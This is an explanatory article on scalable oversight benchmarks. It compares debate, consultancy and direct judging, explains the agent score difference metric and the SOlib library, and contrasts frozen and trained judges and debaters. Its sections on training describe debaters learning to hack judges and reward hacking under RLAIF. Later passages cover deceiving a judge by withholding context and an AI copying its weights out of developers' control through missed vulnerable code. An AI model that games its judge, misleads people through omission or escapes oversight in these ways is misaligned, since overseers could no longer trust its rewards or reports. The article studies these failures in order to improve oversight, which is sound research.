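# Frozen and Trained Judges and Debaters as Fixed Conditions in Oversight Benchmarks

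## What an oversight benchmark compares and what it can hold fixed

Scalable oversight is the problem of giving good feedback to an AI system that is more capable than its supervisor. Developers train chat models partly on people's ratings of their outputs, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery point out in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) that this method depends on a person's ability to judge whether an output is correct or valuable. A person rating a long proof or a large change to a codebase may not be able to tell, in which case the model learns from unreliable ratings.

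Several proposals would have AI systems help supervisors judge more than they could alone. Each is an oversight protocol, a set of rules by which a weaker judge gets information from stronger AI systems and evaluates those systems. An oversight benchmark compares two or more protocols by running them on questions whose answers the experimenters already know. The judge can be a person, but experimenters often use a weaker language model to save money and time.

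### Direct judging, consultancy and debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate and illustrated it with the question of where to go on vacation. In a simplified version, the choice is between Alaska and Bali, and the judge is the traveller.

Under direct judging, the traveller decides alone and picks Bali because it sounds warmer. Experimenters use this condition as a floor. Khan, Hughes and colleagues call it the naive judge in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), and Kenton, Siegel and colleagues call it direct question answering in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). Some tasks also have an information asymmetry, where the debaters can read a source text, such as a short story, but the judge cannot. Experimenters can also add a ceiling there, using a judge who reads the text.

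Consultancy adds one model, which argues to the judge with no opponent. Khan and colleagues take the protocol from Michael and colleagues (2023). Usually, the experimenter assigns the consultant an answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge asks questions before deciding. If the consultant has to defend Bali, the traveller hears about the beaches, but not that her passport will arrive too late unless she happens to ask. In a variant Roger set out in *Open consultancy* (2024), the model chooses its own answer, provided that developers train it to be as convincing as possible.

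Debate adds an opponent. In the original version, both agents see the question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, then the judge reads the exchange and names a winner. The game is zero-sum, so anything that raises one agent's chance of winning lowers the other's equally. When a traveller asks where to go, for example, Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them no longer expects another statement to change the traveller's mind, and resigns. The exchange follows a single line of argument rather than covering everything there is to know about either place, and the hope is that two strong opponents will steer it to the considerations that decide the question.

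That hope depends on a claim by Irving and colleagues that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat its truth in any given setting as an empirical question. They also give a theoretical reason for optimism, in which the judge is an algorithm that runs in polynomial time (roughly, one that stays fast as questions get longer). Such a judge can settle the questions in the class NP, where a correct "yes" comes with a short proof, by checking single answers. If it watches a debate between perfect players, it can settle everything in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Most theorists believe PSPACE is far larger than NP. But Irving and colleagues offer this as an analogy, and perfect play is a strong assumption for a language model.

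Later experiments have changed the debate format considerably. Khan and colleagues assign their two debaters opposite answers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses proposer-critic debate, in which a proposer writes an answer and a critic examines it and may agree with it. Two papers can therefore both report a result for "debate" after testing different formats.

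### The parts of an experiment

Anyone who runs such a comparison has to settle at least these things:

- the protocol, down to who speaks when, at what length, and whether debaters choose their sides
- the task, including what the judge can see of it
- the judge, with its prompt
- the debaters, with theirs
- the optimisation applied to the judge and to the debaters
- the baseline, which may be direct judging, some form of consultancy, or both
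- the metric

The usual metric is judge accuracy, which is how often the judge's verdict matches the correct answer. When a debater writes its own answer, a benchmark can also measure proposer accuracy, which is how often that answer is correct. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues prefer the agent score difference, which is an agent's score when arguing for the true answer minus its score when arguing for the false one.

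A fixed condition is a feature that the experimenter keeps the same for every protocol in the comparison. Some features can't be fixed together. Because a debate has two speakers and a consultancy has one, an experimenter comparing them can defensibly fix either the transcript length or the words per speaker, but not both. Khan and colleagues capped every transcript at 900 words over three rounds, so that no protocol gave the judge more to read than another. A consultant therefore had 300 words for each argument, and a debater had 150. If they had fixed the words per speaker instead, the debate transcripts would have been twice as long as the consultancy transcripts.

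A component that stays the same across conditions can still favour one of them. Kenton and colleagues suspect that ordinary language model training favours direct question answering over judging debates, because users mostly ask questions and benchmarks mostly score answers. If they are right, using the same judge in both conditions puts debate at a slight disadvantage.

A benchmark score depends on the whole combination of parts, so debate has no single accuracy. When Khan and colleagues gave the same debates to different judges, they got different accuracies. Elasky and colleagues compared debate with consultancy for five pairs of debater and judge, scoring the judge by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers. Debate helped three of the pairs and made no detectable difference to the other two. For one pair on the same coding task, debate's gain over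 consultancy was 14.0 percentage points under the main prompt and 7.3 under a simpler one.

The choice of baseline also matters. Kenton and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy on every task they tried, but acknowledged that consultancy is probably a weak baseline because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. A large gap between the two protocols may therefore be due mostly to the weakness of consultancy.

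### Training terms

The optimisation entry in the list above covers several quite different procedures, and the rest of the subject depends on telling them apart.

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which changes its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). In supervised fine-tuning, each example contains the desired output, and the model learns to reproduce it. For a judge, the desired output could be a person's verdict on the same transcript.

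Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with the better response in each pair labeled. It raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one, while limiting how far the model moves from its starting point. Arnesen, Rein and Michael used DPO to train debaters in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). They chose it over standard reinforcement learning because it is easier to implement and tune.

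Reinforcement learning (RL) needs no example outputs because the model produces its own. Each output receives a numerical reward, and training makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. If an AI judge supplies the reward, the method is reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Self-play training applies DPO or RL to the outcomes of debates between a model and itself or a copy.

Unlike all of these methods, best-of-N does not change the model's weights. The experimenter draws N outputs and keeps the one that a scorer rates highest.

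### Better verdicts or better rewards

A benchmark may measure whether a protocol helps a judge reach correct verdicts, or whether those verdicts, used as a reward, would train a model to give correct answers. Arcadia Alignment draws this distinction in *Debate with self play best of n optimization* (2026) and says that most published experiments address only the verdicts. Irving and colleagues originally proposed debate as a training method and expected the trained agent to state its answer at test time without debating. For this reason, Arcadia Alignment treats proposer accuracy as the measure that ultimately matters.

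Researchers can study verdicts without training a debater by prompting models to argue, showing the transcripts to a judge, and counting how often the verdict matches the known answer. This measures how accurate that judge is when reading those arguments, which may be all that someone who wants help with a decision today needs.

Using a judge to supply training rewards is harder than using it to score a test, because training changes the arguments the judge reads. For example, a judge might accept any solution that says an earlier referee checked it. Prompted debaters almost never write this, so it might appear once in a thousand test transcripts and barely affect the judge's measured accuracy. But if a model is trained on this judge's verdicts, the rare output that invents a referee earns undeserved reward and gradually becomes common. The judge hasn't changed, but its accuracy is very low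 on the arguments it now reads. Winning verdicts by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right is called judge hacking.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a model on mathematics problems against a judge with frozen weights. Without a critic, the judge's verdicts matched the correct answers less and less as training went on, but they stayed reliable for much longer when a critic was present. Scoring the judge only once, before training, would have missed this difference.

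*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) reports a related result about reward models, which score outputs during RL. Reward models that were accurate on other models' outputs but inaccurate on those of the model in training trained that model poorly and tended to cause reward hacking. Accuracy alone also predicted the model's improvement less well than the spread of the rewards did. This makes sense because a judge that gives every attempt at a problem nearly the same score provides little signal for the update, even if it scores the better attempts slightly higher.

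Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested only untrained debaters and describe their results as a proxy that gives little evidence about training. Arcadia Alignment is more hopeful and calls success under best-of-N a necessary but not sufficient condition for success under RL. I find "not sufficient" hard to dispute, but "necessary" seems less secure. Over many updates, RL can build up behaviour that the starting model would almost never produce, however many samples one drew, so a critic that is useless before training might learn to be useful.

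Training the debaters does not make the two measurements agree either. According to the review of earlier work in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Wells and colleagues (2026) found that RL with a weaker judge raised accuracy on mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to hack the judge. That run would look like a success if measured by proposer accuracy alone, but not if measured by the judge's record.

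### Frozen is not the same as off the shelf

A frozen judge's weights do not change during the experiment. An off-the-shelf judge is used as its developer released it, with no training on the protocol's transcripts. People often confuse the two, but a judge that was trained on those transcripts before the experiment and then frozen is not off-the-shelf.

The judge in the 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, an off-the-shelf model whose weights were frozen. Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned their judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo, on human verdicts about debates and consultancies, then used its verdicts to train debaters. That judge was frozen while the debaters learned, but it was not off the shelf. Anthropic (2023) had already described a design in which the judge trains extensively on debates from a fixed population of debaters, using questions with known answers,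 alongside self-play for the debaters.

A judge can change even when its weights are frozen. For one set of runs, Kenton and colleagues made their judge much worse without changing its weights, by switching off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. Human judges don't fit neatly into the frozen or trained category, because they can't be prevented from learning as they work. Khan and colleagues put 30 people through a training phase and kept 21 after a test phase, so their human judges were closer to fine-tuned models than to off-the-shelf ones.

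Crossing the judge's state with the debaters' state gives six kinds of experiment. The judge is frozen in all of them.

| | Prompted debaters | Debaters selected at inference | Trained debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-the-shelf judge | Verdicts of a released model on ordinary arguments: Elasky and colleagues; Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues | Verdicts on arguments picked for persuasiveness or win rate: Khan and colleagues; Kenton and colleagues (2024); Arcadia Alignment | A released model's verdicts as the reward: Kenton and colleagues (2026) |
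| Fine-tuned judge | The effect of practice at judging, with the arguments unchanged | Whether that practice still helps once a scorer picks the arguments | A practised judge's verdicts as the reward: Arnesen and colleagues |

"Selected at inference" means best-of-N or a similar method, in which the debater's weights don't change but the judge sees only the arguments that a scorer preferred. These experiments fall between the other two columns because they put more pressure on the judge than plain prompting does, but the debater doesn't carry any learning from one question to the next.

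The judge's training varies down each column, and how hard the debaters press on the judge's weaknesses varies along each row. Khan and colleagues and Arnesen and colleagues differ in both, although both papers study debates about short stories that the judge cannot read. Kenton and colleagues did not find the advantage they were looking for in debate over direct question answering, and suggested in 2024 that some fine-tuning on judging debates might produce it. A clean test of that suggestion would stay within one column, changing only the judge and keeping the same debaters and questions.

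## How the agent score difference benchmark sets its conditions

Researchers have proposed many oversight protocols besides debate, including market-making and self-critique, but most experiments up to 2024 tested debate, using methods suited to it. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues presented their benchmark at a workshop of the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025 as a way to measure any protocol on the same scale. It consists of a metric, the agent score difference (ASD), and a Python library, SOlib, that computes it. The agent is the stronger model under supervision, whatever its role in the protocol. The accompanying experiment uses an off-the-shelf judge and prompted agents, without training either.

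### Why the benchmark drops judge accuracy

In a protocol that Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues call OpenTrust, the agent picks its own answer and the judge believes whatever it picks. On a sample of GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems, they found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer over 90% of the time. An OpenTrust judge would therefore be right over 90% of the time, and a weak judge that weighed the arguments would struggle to match that. But OpenTrust provides no oversight. If a later model preferred the wrong answer, the judge would accept it just as readily, and the earlier accuracy figure would not reveal this risk.

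Accuracy also needs a baseline, and the usual ones are weak. A naive judge has less information than a judge who has read a debate, especially when the debaters can quote a text that the judge can't see. Experimenters therefore turned to random consultancy, in which the consultant's answer is assigned at random, though Kenton and colleagues themselves suspected that this baseline was weak too. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues argue that when debate beats random consultancy, the result amounts to finding that hearing both sides every time is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time. That finding is useful, but it doesn't show how debate ranks against a third protocol.

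The objection goes a little too far, because part of the gap reflects how one-sided persuasion affects a listener, which nobody could have deduced from the design. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) recounts that in the human experiments of Michael and colleagues, many of the judges' errors under consultancy arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

Letting the consultant choose its side removes the handicap but, as with OpenTrust, makes the result depend on how honest current models are. In Elasky and colleagues' proposer-critic format, consultancy is the same setup without the critic, and no model has to defend an answer known to be false. This makes the baseline fairer, though it still depends on what today's proposers tend to write.

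### The agent score difference

To compute ASD, the experimenter runs the protocol twice on each question. In one run the agent argues for the true answer, and p(true) is the probability the judge then gives to the true answer. In the other run the agent argues for the false answer, and p(false) is the probability the judge then gives to the false answer. The metric is

ASD = log p(true) − log p(false)

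Suppose the judge gives the agent's answer a probability of 0.8 when the agent is truthful and 0.6 when it lies. Using natural logarithms, ASD is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. The two probabilities can add up to more than 1 because they come from different runs. A positive ASD means that the agent scores higher by telling the truth than by lying. OpenTrust has an ASD of zero because the judge gives the agent's answer a probability of 1 in both runs.

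The definition also makes the naive judge a usable baseline. This judge reads no arguments, so its two probabilities add up to one, and the agent score difference (ASD) is the log-odds it already gives the true answer. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues compare this to supervised learning, in which the agent earns its score by agreeing with what the supervisor already believes. If the judge already knows most of the answers, the agent has good reason to be truthful without any protocol, and a protocol is useful only if it strengthens that incentive.

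To estimate how a protocol will fare with more capable agents, the paper defines expected agent score (EAS), which is what the agent can expect to earn given how often it argues for each side:

EAS = q · log p(true) + (1 − q) · log p(false)

Here q is the probability that the agent argues for the true answer. Setting q to one half reproduces the random assignment of earlier experiments. The authors prefer to let the incentive determine it:

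q = e^(ASD/β) / (1 + e^(ASD/β))

The parameter β controls how closely the agent follows its incentive. When β is near zero, the agent always argues for the side with the higher reward, and when β is very large, it picks a side at random. In the example above, with β set to 1, the agent argues for the truth about 57% of the time and its EAS is about −0.35. An agent that persuades the judge more strongly has an EAS closer to zero. Plotting ASD against EAS for several agents gives a slope, and a positive slope suggests that the protocol will reward truth more as agents become more persuasive. EAS serves the purpose that Elo ratings, which rank debaters by their wins, served in the work of Khan and colleagues.

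### What SOlib needs from a user

SOlib builds this procedure from two classes. An Agent receives the exchange so far and an "answer case" (the side it must argue), and returns text. A Protocol holds the judge and settings such as the number of turns, and its run method plays out one exchange and returns the judge's probability. To test a new protocol, a user writes a subclass of Protocol with its own run method, then calls the experiment method with agent models, a judge model and a set of questions with labelled answers. The library needs the labels to identify the false side before it can assign an agent to argue for it.

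The user can supply any judge and any agents, so in principle a fine-tuned judge or a trained debater could be used in place of a released model. SOlib standardises the procedure and the score, but leaves the user to decide whether the judge and debaters are frozen or trained. The authors also expect the framework to extend beyond true and false answers to tasks where each possible behaviour has a quality rating.

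### The GSM8K experiment

For their own test, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues used 100 GSM8K questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a plausible wrong solution to each one. It was instructed to prefer conceptual mistakes to arithmetic slips, because an agent with a calculator would rarely make arithmetic slips. The test used five agent configurations: Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3 without one. The judge was always gpt-4o-mini without a calculator, so the agents that had one had an advantage in tools as well as ability.

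The judge gave its probabilities under four protocols. In NaiveJudge, it saw only the question and the possible answers. In Propaganda, a simplified model of RLHF, it read a single argument for one side. Consultancy added follow-up questions and ran for two or four turns, with either party starting. Debate also ran for two or four turns, with the debaters speaking in sequence or simultaneously.

The results use Brier scores, which penalise squared error, because logarithms become infinite when a judge reports a probability of zero. The agent score difference (ASD) then simplifies to twice the difference between p(true) and p(false), so it ranges from −2 to 2. The expected judge score, in the last column, weights the judge's own score by how often the agent would argue for each side, and values closer to zero are better.

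| Protocol | ASD | Slope of ASD against EAS | Expected judge score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, simultaneous, 4 turns | 1.423 | 1.591 | −0.142 |
| Debate, sequential, 2 turns | 1.387 | 1.960 | −0.151 |
| Debate, simultaneous, 2 turns | 1.383 | 0.674 | −0.158 |
| Debate, sequential, 4 turns | 1.366 | 1.130 | −0.156 |
| NaiveJudge | 1.235 | none | −0.238 |
| Propaganda | 1.229 | 12.063 | −0.341 |
| Consultancy, client first, 2 turns | 0.367 | −1.709 | −0.545 |
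| Consultancy, consultant first, 2 turns | 0.348 | 6.822 | −0.562 |
| Consultancy, consultant first, 4 turns | 0.327 | 1.870 | −0.629 |
| Consultancy, client first, 4 turns | 0.283 | −7.164 | −0.626 |

All four versions of debate scored slightly higher than NaiveJudge, the judge alone. Converted back into probabilities, the scores show that the judge alone gave the correct answer a probability of about 0.81 on average, and the best debate raised this to about 0.86. The authors call the experiment small and ask for more questions to increase statistical significance. They found no significant effect from adding turns or changing the speaking order, and suspect that the questions were too easy to show one. In the original theory of debate, extra turns help only with harder classes of problem.

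Propaganda and NaiveJudge have nearly the same ASD. In this simple model of RLHF, then, a judge who read the agent's argument gave the agent no more reason to be truthful than a judge who ignored it.

Consultancy did far worse than either. The paper attributes this to the interaction between judge and consultant, which it suggests lets the consultant manipulate the judge. That may be right, but the prompts also differed. Propaganda agents received the debate prompt, which mentions an opponent and asks for a plausible interpretation that would make the assigned answer right. Consultants were told that the correctness of their arguments did not matter and that their sole goal was to convince. Either the interaction or the prompt could have lowered the score, and running Propaganda with the consultant's prompt would separate the two effects.

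The slopes deserve even less weight, since each comes from at most five agent configurations. The authors interpret the positive slopes for debate as reproducing Khan and colleagues' finding that more persuasive debaters lead to more truthful answers. But Propaganda's slope is about six times the steepest one for debate, and the slopes for the four versions of consultancy differ in sign.

The experiment holds the questions, the judge, the judge's prompt and the set of agents constant across protocols. The judge's prompt asks only for the symbol of an answer, so the judge can't work through the problem in writing first. The agents' prompts and the amount of text vary. Because the experiment capped the words per argument, rather than per transcript as Khan and colleagues did, a debate gave the judge more to read than a piece of propaganda did.

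### Prompted lies and learned lies

ASD is meant to describe a training incentive, but no agent learns during the experiment. The experimenter tells a model which side to argue and assumes that it argues roughly as a model trained to favour that side would. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that all such results assume current models can simulate aligned and misaligned behaviour "reasonably well". They add that trends among existing models may not hold for superhuman ones, and that a protocol might do well only in domains where someone already knows the answers.

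The assumption matters most for the lying agent. A released model has had little practice defending false answers to a particular judge, and may not argue for them as well as it could. If the judge gives the lying agent's answer a probability of 0.2 and the truthful agent's answer 0.8, ASD is about 1.39. If training raised the lying agent's figure to 0.6 and left the truthful agent's unchanged, ASD would drop to 0.29 with the same protocol and judge. Training might also teach a model to disregard the side its prompt assigns.

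To test whether prompted agents are a good stand-in for trained ones, researchers could rank several protocols by ASD using prompted agents, then train a fresh copy of the agent under each protocol, rewarding it with the judge's score and letting it choose its side. Prompted behaviour would be a poor stand-in if the trained agents' truthfulness put the protocols in a different order, or if an agent drifted towards false answers under a protocol with a clearly positive ASD. A smaller test would train one agent to win with true answers and another to win with false ones, then recompute ASD with those two.

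The 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues, which trained debaters against a weaker judge, suggests one way the premise could fail. Once one debater had given a flawed derivation, convincing the judge of the true solution seemed considerably harder to learn than pointing out mistakes or exploiting the judge's blind spots. An agent can be prompted to argue either side immediately, but an agent in training may never discover the honest argument that would have scored highest. ASD compares only the scores, so it doesn't measure how hard each argument is to learn.

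A mean over 100 questions can also hide the few on which an agent scores higher by lying, so the authors propose measuring worst-case ASD in future work. Their example is code review, where one piece of vulnerable code that the judge misses might let an AI system copy its own weights out of the developer's control.

### How the judge's confidence enters the score

In a simultaneous debate between identical debaters, the judge reads the same transcript whichever debater counts as the agent, so its probabilities for the true and false answers add up to one. ASD then becomes log p(true) − log(1 − p(true)), the judge's log-odds for the true answer. The paper's introduction describes this as equivalent to judge accuracy, which is correct only if accuracy is measured with a score that reflects the judge's confidence.

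If a judge gives the true answer a probability of 0.8, the odds are 4 to 1 and ASD is log 4, or about 1.39. Doubling the log-odds raises the odds to 16 to 1, the probability to about 0.94, and ASD to about 2.77. Doing this on every question doubles average ASD but leaves accuracy unchanged, because the judge still picks the same answers. An experimenter can cause this without retraining the judge. If the probabilities come from the likelihoods that a language model gives to each answer symbol, halving the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens those likelihoods, is enough. The effect is smaller under Brier scoring, where the same change raises ASD from 1.2 to about 1.76.

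EAS also changes with the judge, although it is presented as a pure measure of the agent's capability. With logarithmic scores and β at 1, raising the judge's probability from 0.8 to 0.94 raises EAS from about −0.50 to −0.22, even if the debaters' statements stay the same. In simultaneous debate, both quantities depend only on the judge's probability, so a sharper judge raises both on any question where it favors the correct answer. Some of the positive slope for debate may therefore come from the arithmetic.

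*Inference-Only Debate Experiments Using Math Problems* (Panickssery, Sudhir and Kaunismaa, 2024), an earlier study by the same three researchers, shows how much the choice of models can matter. It also used 100 GSM8K questions with generated wrong answers, but it had four judges and seven debaters and scored the results by judge accuracy. Debate did not consistently beat the naive judge, and more persuasive debaters did not make judges more accurate. For a naive judge and for simultaneous debate, ASD depends only on the probability that the judge gives to the true answer, so the better results in 2025 must be at least partly due to the new judge, the new debaters and their tools, or counting confidence as well as verdicts. The earlier study also found some evidence that judges favour debaters similar to themselves. For instance, the GPT-3.5 Turbo judge sided most often with the GPT-3.5 Turbo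 debater.

A different judge can reverse a ranking. In one comparison, *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the stronger models. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, debate scored 63.9% and double consultancy, which shows the judge two independent answers, scored 60.9%. With the smaller Gemma-3-4B as judge, debate scored 50.0% and double consultancy 52.2%. The gaps are small, but the reversal is a reason not to generalise the SOlib ranking beyond gpt-4o-mini.

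### Use of the benchmark since 2025

Other researchers seem to have made little use of the library so far. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites the benchmark paper for its criticism of consultancy and for its metric, but studies participants who see open consultancy either alone or with an added intervention. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* reports accuracy.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues listed market-making among the candidate protocols to compare. Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025) tested it in *From Competition to Coordination*, using their own code and without citing the benchmark. One copy of a model, the market maker, states a probability. Another copy, the trader, writes the argument it expects to shift that probability most. The two copies take turns until the last three probabilities lie within 0.2 of one another or the market maker has given ten judgments.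 The accuracy of the final judgment ranged from 3.5 percentage points below that of the first to 20.1 points above it, depending on the model and dataset. The researchers assumed that both copies act in good faith and did not study deceptive traders. ASD could fill that gap, because it would require one run with a trader arguing for the truth and another with a trader arguing against it.

The benchmark's first author has since moved to a different measure. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) treats an agent's output as information that helps a person make a decision. This covers a kind of deception that a choice between a true and a false answer leaves out. In one example, a person gives an event a probability of 0.1. One fact raises this to 0.4, and a second fact, which puts the first in context, lowers it to 0.2. An agent rewarded for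 the immediate value of what it reveals will mention only the first fact, deceiving the person without saying anything false.

Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's proposed remedy lets further copies of the model add information and rewards each copy according to the person's final view. But if an objection that takes little effort seems to refute a true claim, and only a reply that takes a great deal of effort can rescue it, the agent gets more reward by withholding the claim. The two researchers would like to prove that the information an agent gives falls short of the best it could give by no more than an amount tied to the effort of defending the truth, but they have not yet done so for their own mechanism. They suggest using this shortfall to measure the quality of an oversight protocol. The measure would not depend on a model prompted to lie, since it concerns what a reward-maximising agent would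 choose.

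## Off-the-shelf judges with frozen weights

An experimenter can freeze a released model's weights simply by not training it further, but keeping the judge the same under every protocol takes more care. Its verdicts also depend on the material it reads, the instructions in its prompt and how much it may write before answering.

### What freezing covers

An experimenter can't give a judge exactly the same prompt under every protocol, because the prompt has to explain who is speaking. In their 2024 comparison, Kenton and colleagues told debate judges to decide which debater was correct, and told consultancy judges to question a consultant who might be arguing for either answer. The advice on weighing evidence and the form of the verdict can stay the same across protocols, and mostly did in their prompts.

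A judge's answers also depend on its sampling settings. At temperature zero a model nearly always gives its most likely answer, while at higher temperatures it sometimes gives another. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* used temperature zero for commercial judges and default settings for open-weight ones, so its comparison of the two groups varies both the models and the settings.

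The experimenter also has to decide how much the judge may reason. Kenton and colleagues' default prompt asked for only the answer. When they let the judge reason step by step first, its accuracy fell or did not change significantly. They suspect that a weak judge's own reasoning made it disregard better reasoning in the transcript.

On reading tasks, judges' access to the source also has to stay fixed. Kenton and colleagues' judges saw only the passages that debaters quoted, and a tool marked whether each quotation matched the article word for word. That tool may help judges more than the arguments do. Kenton and colleagues point out that judges in Khan and colleagues' experiments did better with the quotations alone than with quotations and arguments.

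Even when all of this stays constant, the judge's task varies by protocol. In consultancy, the judge asks questions between turns and so writes part of the transcript it later assesses, whereas in Kenton and colleagues' debates it only read the transcript. A model that asks poor questions would therefore do worse under consultancy for a reason largely unrelated to how well it weighs arguments.

A judge with frozen weights can still be more competent on some kinds of transcript than on others. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate*, Claude Opus 4.5 debated 100 pairs of statements about little-known developments in science and technology, and eight released models chose between the statements before and after reading the debates. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Gemma-3-4B's fell on the same debates from 72.3% to 47.5%, slightly worse than guessing. The other six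 models showed no significant change.

The same judge can respond to two protocols in opposite ways. In a further test, Claude Sonnet 4's system prompt contained either a true or a false general belief about the topic. With a true belief, the judge's accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% after a debate but fell from 92% to 75% after a consultancy. With a false belief, it fell from 13.1% to 8.1% after a debate but rose from 11% to 21% after a consultancy. Average accuracy changed little under either protocol, so the average alone would have hidden the difference.

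### The case for leaving the judge untrained

Four claims in favor of an off-the-shelf judge are each partly true: it is cheap, other researchers can repeat the experiment with the same model, nobody has to label transcripts to train it, and the same judge evaluates every protocol.

Using off-the-shelf models as judges saves money. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate* reports 507 decisions by people and more than 75,000 by language models. Elasky and colleagues estimated that running full debates on 976 programming problems with one pair of mid-sized models cost about $58, excluding the cost of the proposer's answers. But model verdicts are only useful if they resemble the verdicts we care about, and in the first study they often didn't. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, while most of the models' accuracy didn't improve.

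Part of that contrast comes from the judges' starting accuracy. The five commercial models already scored about 85% or more, which left them less room to improve. When the researchers used the system prompt to lower the models' starting accuracy to about 50%, GPT-4o gained 7 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 10. But Gemma-3-4B had plenty of room to improve without such a prompt and got much worse, so starting accuracy can't explain the whole contrast.

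Anyone can download an open-weight judge and run it again, which is partly why Kenton and colleagues included the small model Gemma 7B. If a judge runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can withdraw it, and outsiders can't inspect the weights to confirm that they are the same. Elasky and colleagues therefore recorded the provider, model identifier and dates of each run and kept the transcripts, so others can at least give the same debates to a new judge.

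An off-the-shelf judge doesn't need labelled transcripts, which saves a good deal of preparation. Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned their judge on 1,611 transcripts with human verdicts, and estimated that about a tenth of those verdicts might be wrong. An untrained judge also can't pick up the quirks of one protocol's training set. However, a benchmark already needs questions with known answers, so the labels are often available. And no released model is literally untrained, because its developer has trained it heavily on material that the experimenter didn't choose and usually can't see.

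Scoring every protocol with one judge is appealing because differences in scores then can't come from differences between judges. But they can still come from how well that judge suits each kind of transcript. This problem is more serious than the others because more money or better records won't remove it. Kenton and colleagues, for example, suspect that ordinary training favours direct questions. If that lowers debate's score, testing on more questions would only measure the lowered score more precisely.

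Their own checks partly support this. Judges tended to favour an answer because of its position in the list, and did so more in debate than under the other protocols, as one might expect from a model unfamiliar with the format. But adding six worked examples to the judge's prompt made no significant difference. If unfamiliarity were the only problem, the examples should have helped, as four examples did for a judge in Khan and colleagues' experiments. Fine-tuning the judge is the more direct remedy, though it gives up the advantages of a judge that needs no training.

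A separate test of how well models judge debates would make the matter easier to settle. *Debatable Intelligence* (2025) provided a partial test by comparing models' ratings of debate speeches with people's. The larger models often agreed with people about individual speeches but tended to be harsher, especially on weak ones. The test covered only opening speeches, and the paper describes judging a multi-turn debate as an open challenge.

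### Nine tasks and four judges

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a broad comparison using 128 questions from each of nine tasks and about five million model calls. Each question had two answer options. Three tasks had an information asymmetry: QuALITY, which uses long stories; BoolQ, which uses Wikipedia articles; and a version of GPQA in which the debaters could read an expert's explanation.

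The judge could see all the material in five more tasks: GPQA in its ordinary form, the school and college questions of MMLU, the common misconceptions of TruthfulQA, the artificial logic problems of PrOntoQA, and a version of GSM8K in which the judge had to choose between two short programs. The ninth task, MMMU, added images, which the judge could also see.

Gemini Pro 1.5 played every debater and consultant in the main experiment. Each debate ran for three rounds, with at most 150 words a turn. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5 itself. All four were more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy with a randomly assigned answer, which is a weak baseline. Results were more mixed when debate was compared with direct question answering.

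| Judge | Tasks with a hidden article | Text tasks with nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Debate no better | Debate worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Debate better | Debate better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Debate better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Debate better | Debate worse |

On the task with images, which only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge, debate did not differ significantly from direct answering. Every judge did better when given the hidden article than when given a debate. Debate thus gave the judges some of the withheld information, but less than they could have got by reading the article.

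Kenton and colleagues give the most weight to the middle two rows when nothing was hidden. They think that Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from the debates, and that Gemini Pro 1.5 was no weaker than the debaters, so they had nothing to teach it. This reading is reasonable, but it means that whether debate beats direct answering depends on which judges one counts. A study with only one of these four judges could have found that debate helps, hurts or makes no difference.

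They also looked at what happens when the stronger model argues for the answer it prefers. For this, they selected existing conversations in which the assigned answer matched the one Gemini Pro 1.5 gave when asked directly. In open debate, the opponent had to defend the other answer. The preferred answer was correct for 88% of questions with a hidden article, 84% of text questions with nothing hidden and 71% of questions with images.

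Under open consultancy, the judge found the consultant about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. As with OpenTrust, this can produce a high score even though the consultant's mistakes earn as much reward as its correct answers. Compared with open consultancy, judges in open debate did a little worse when the first debater had chosen correctly and much better when it had chosen wrongly. The improvement on wrong choices is more useful to anyone who wants to use the verdicts as rewards, but overall accuracy can hide it.

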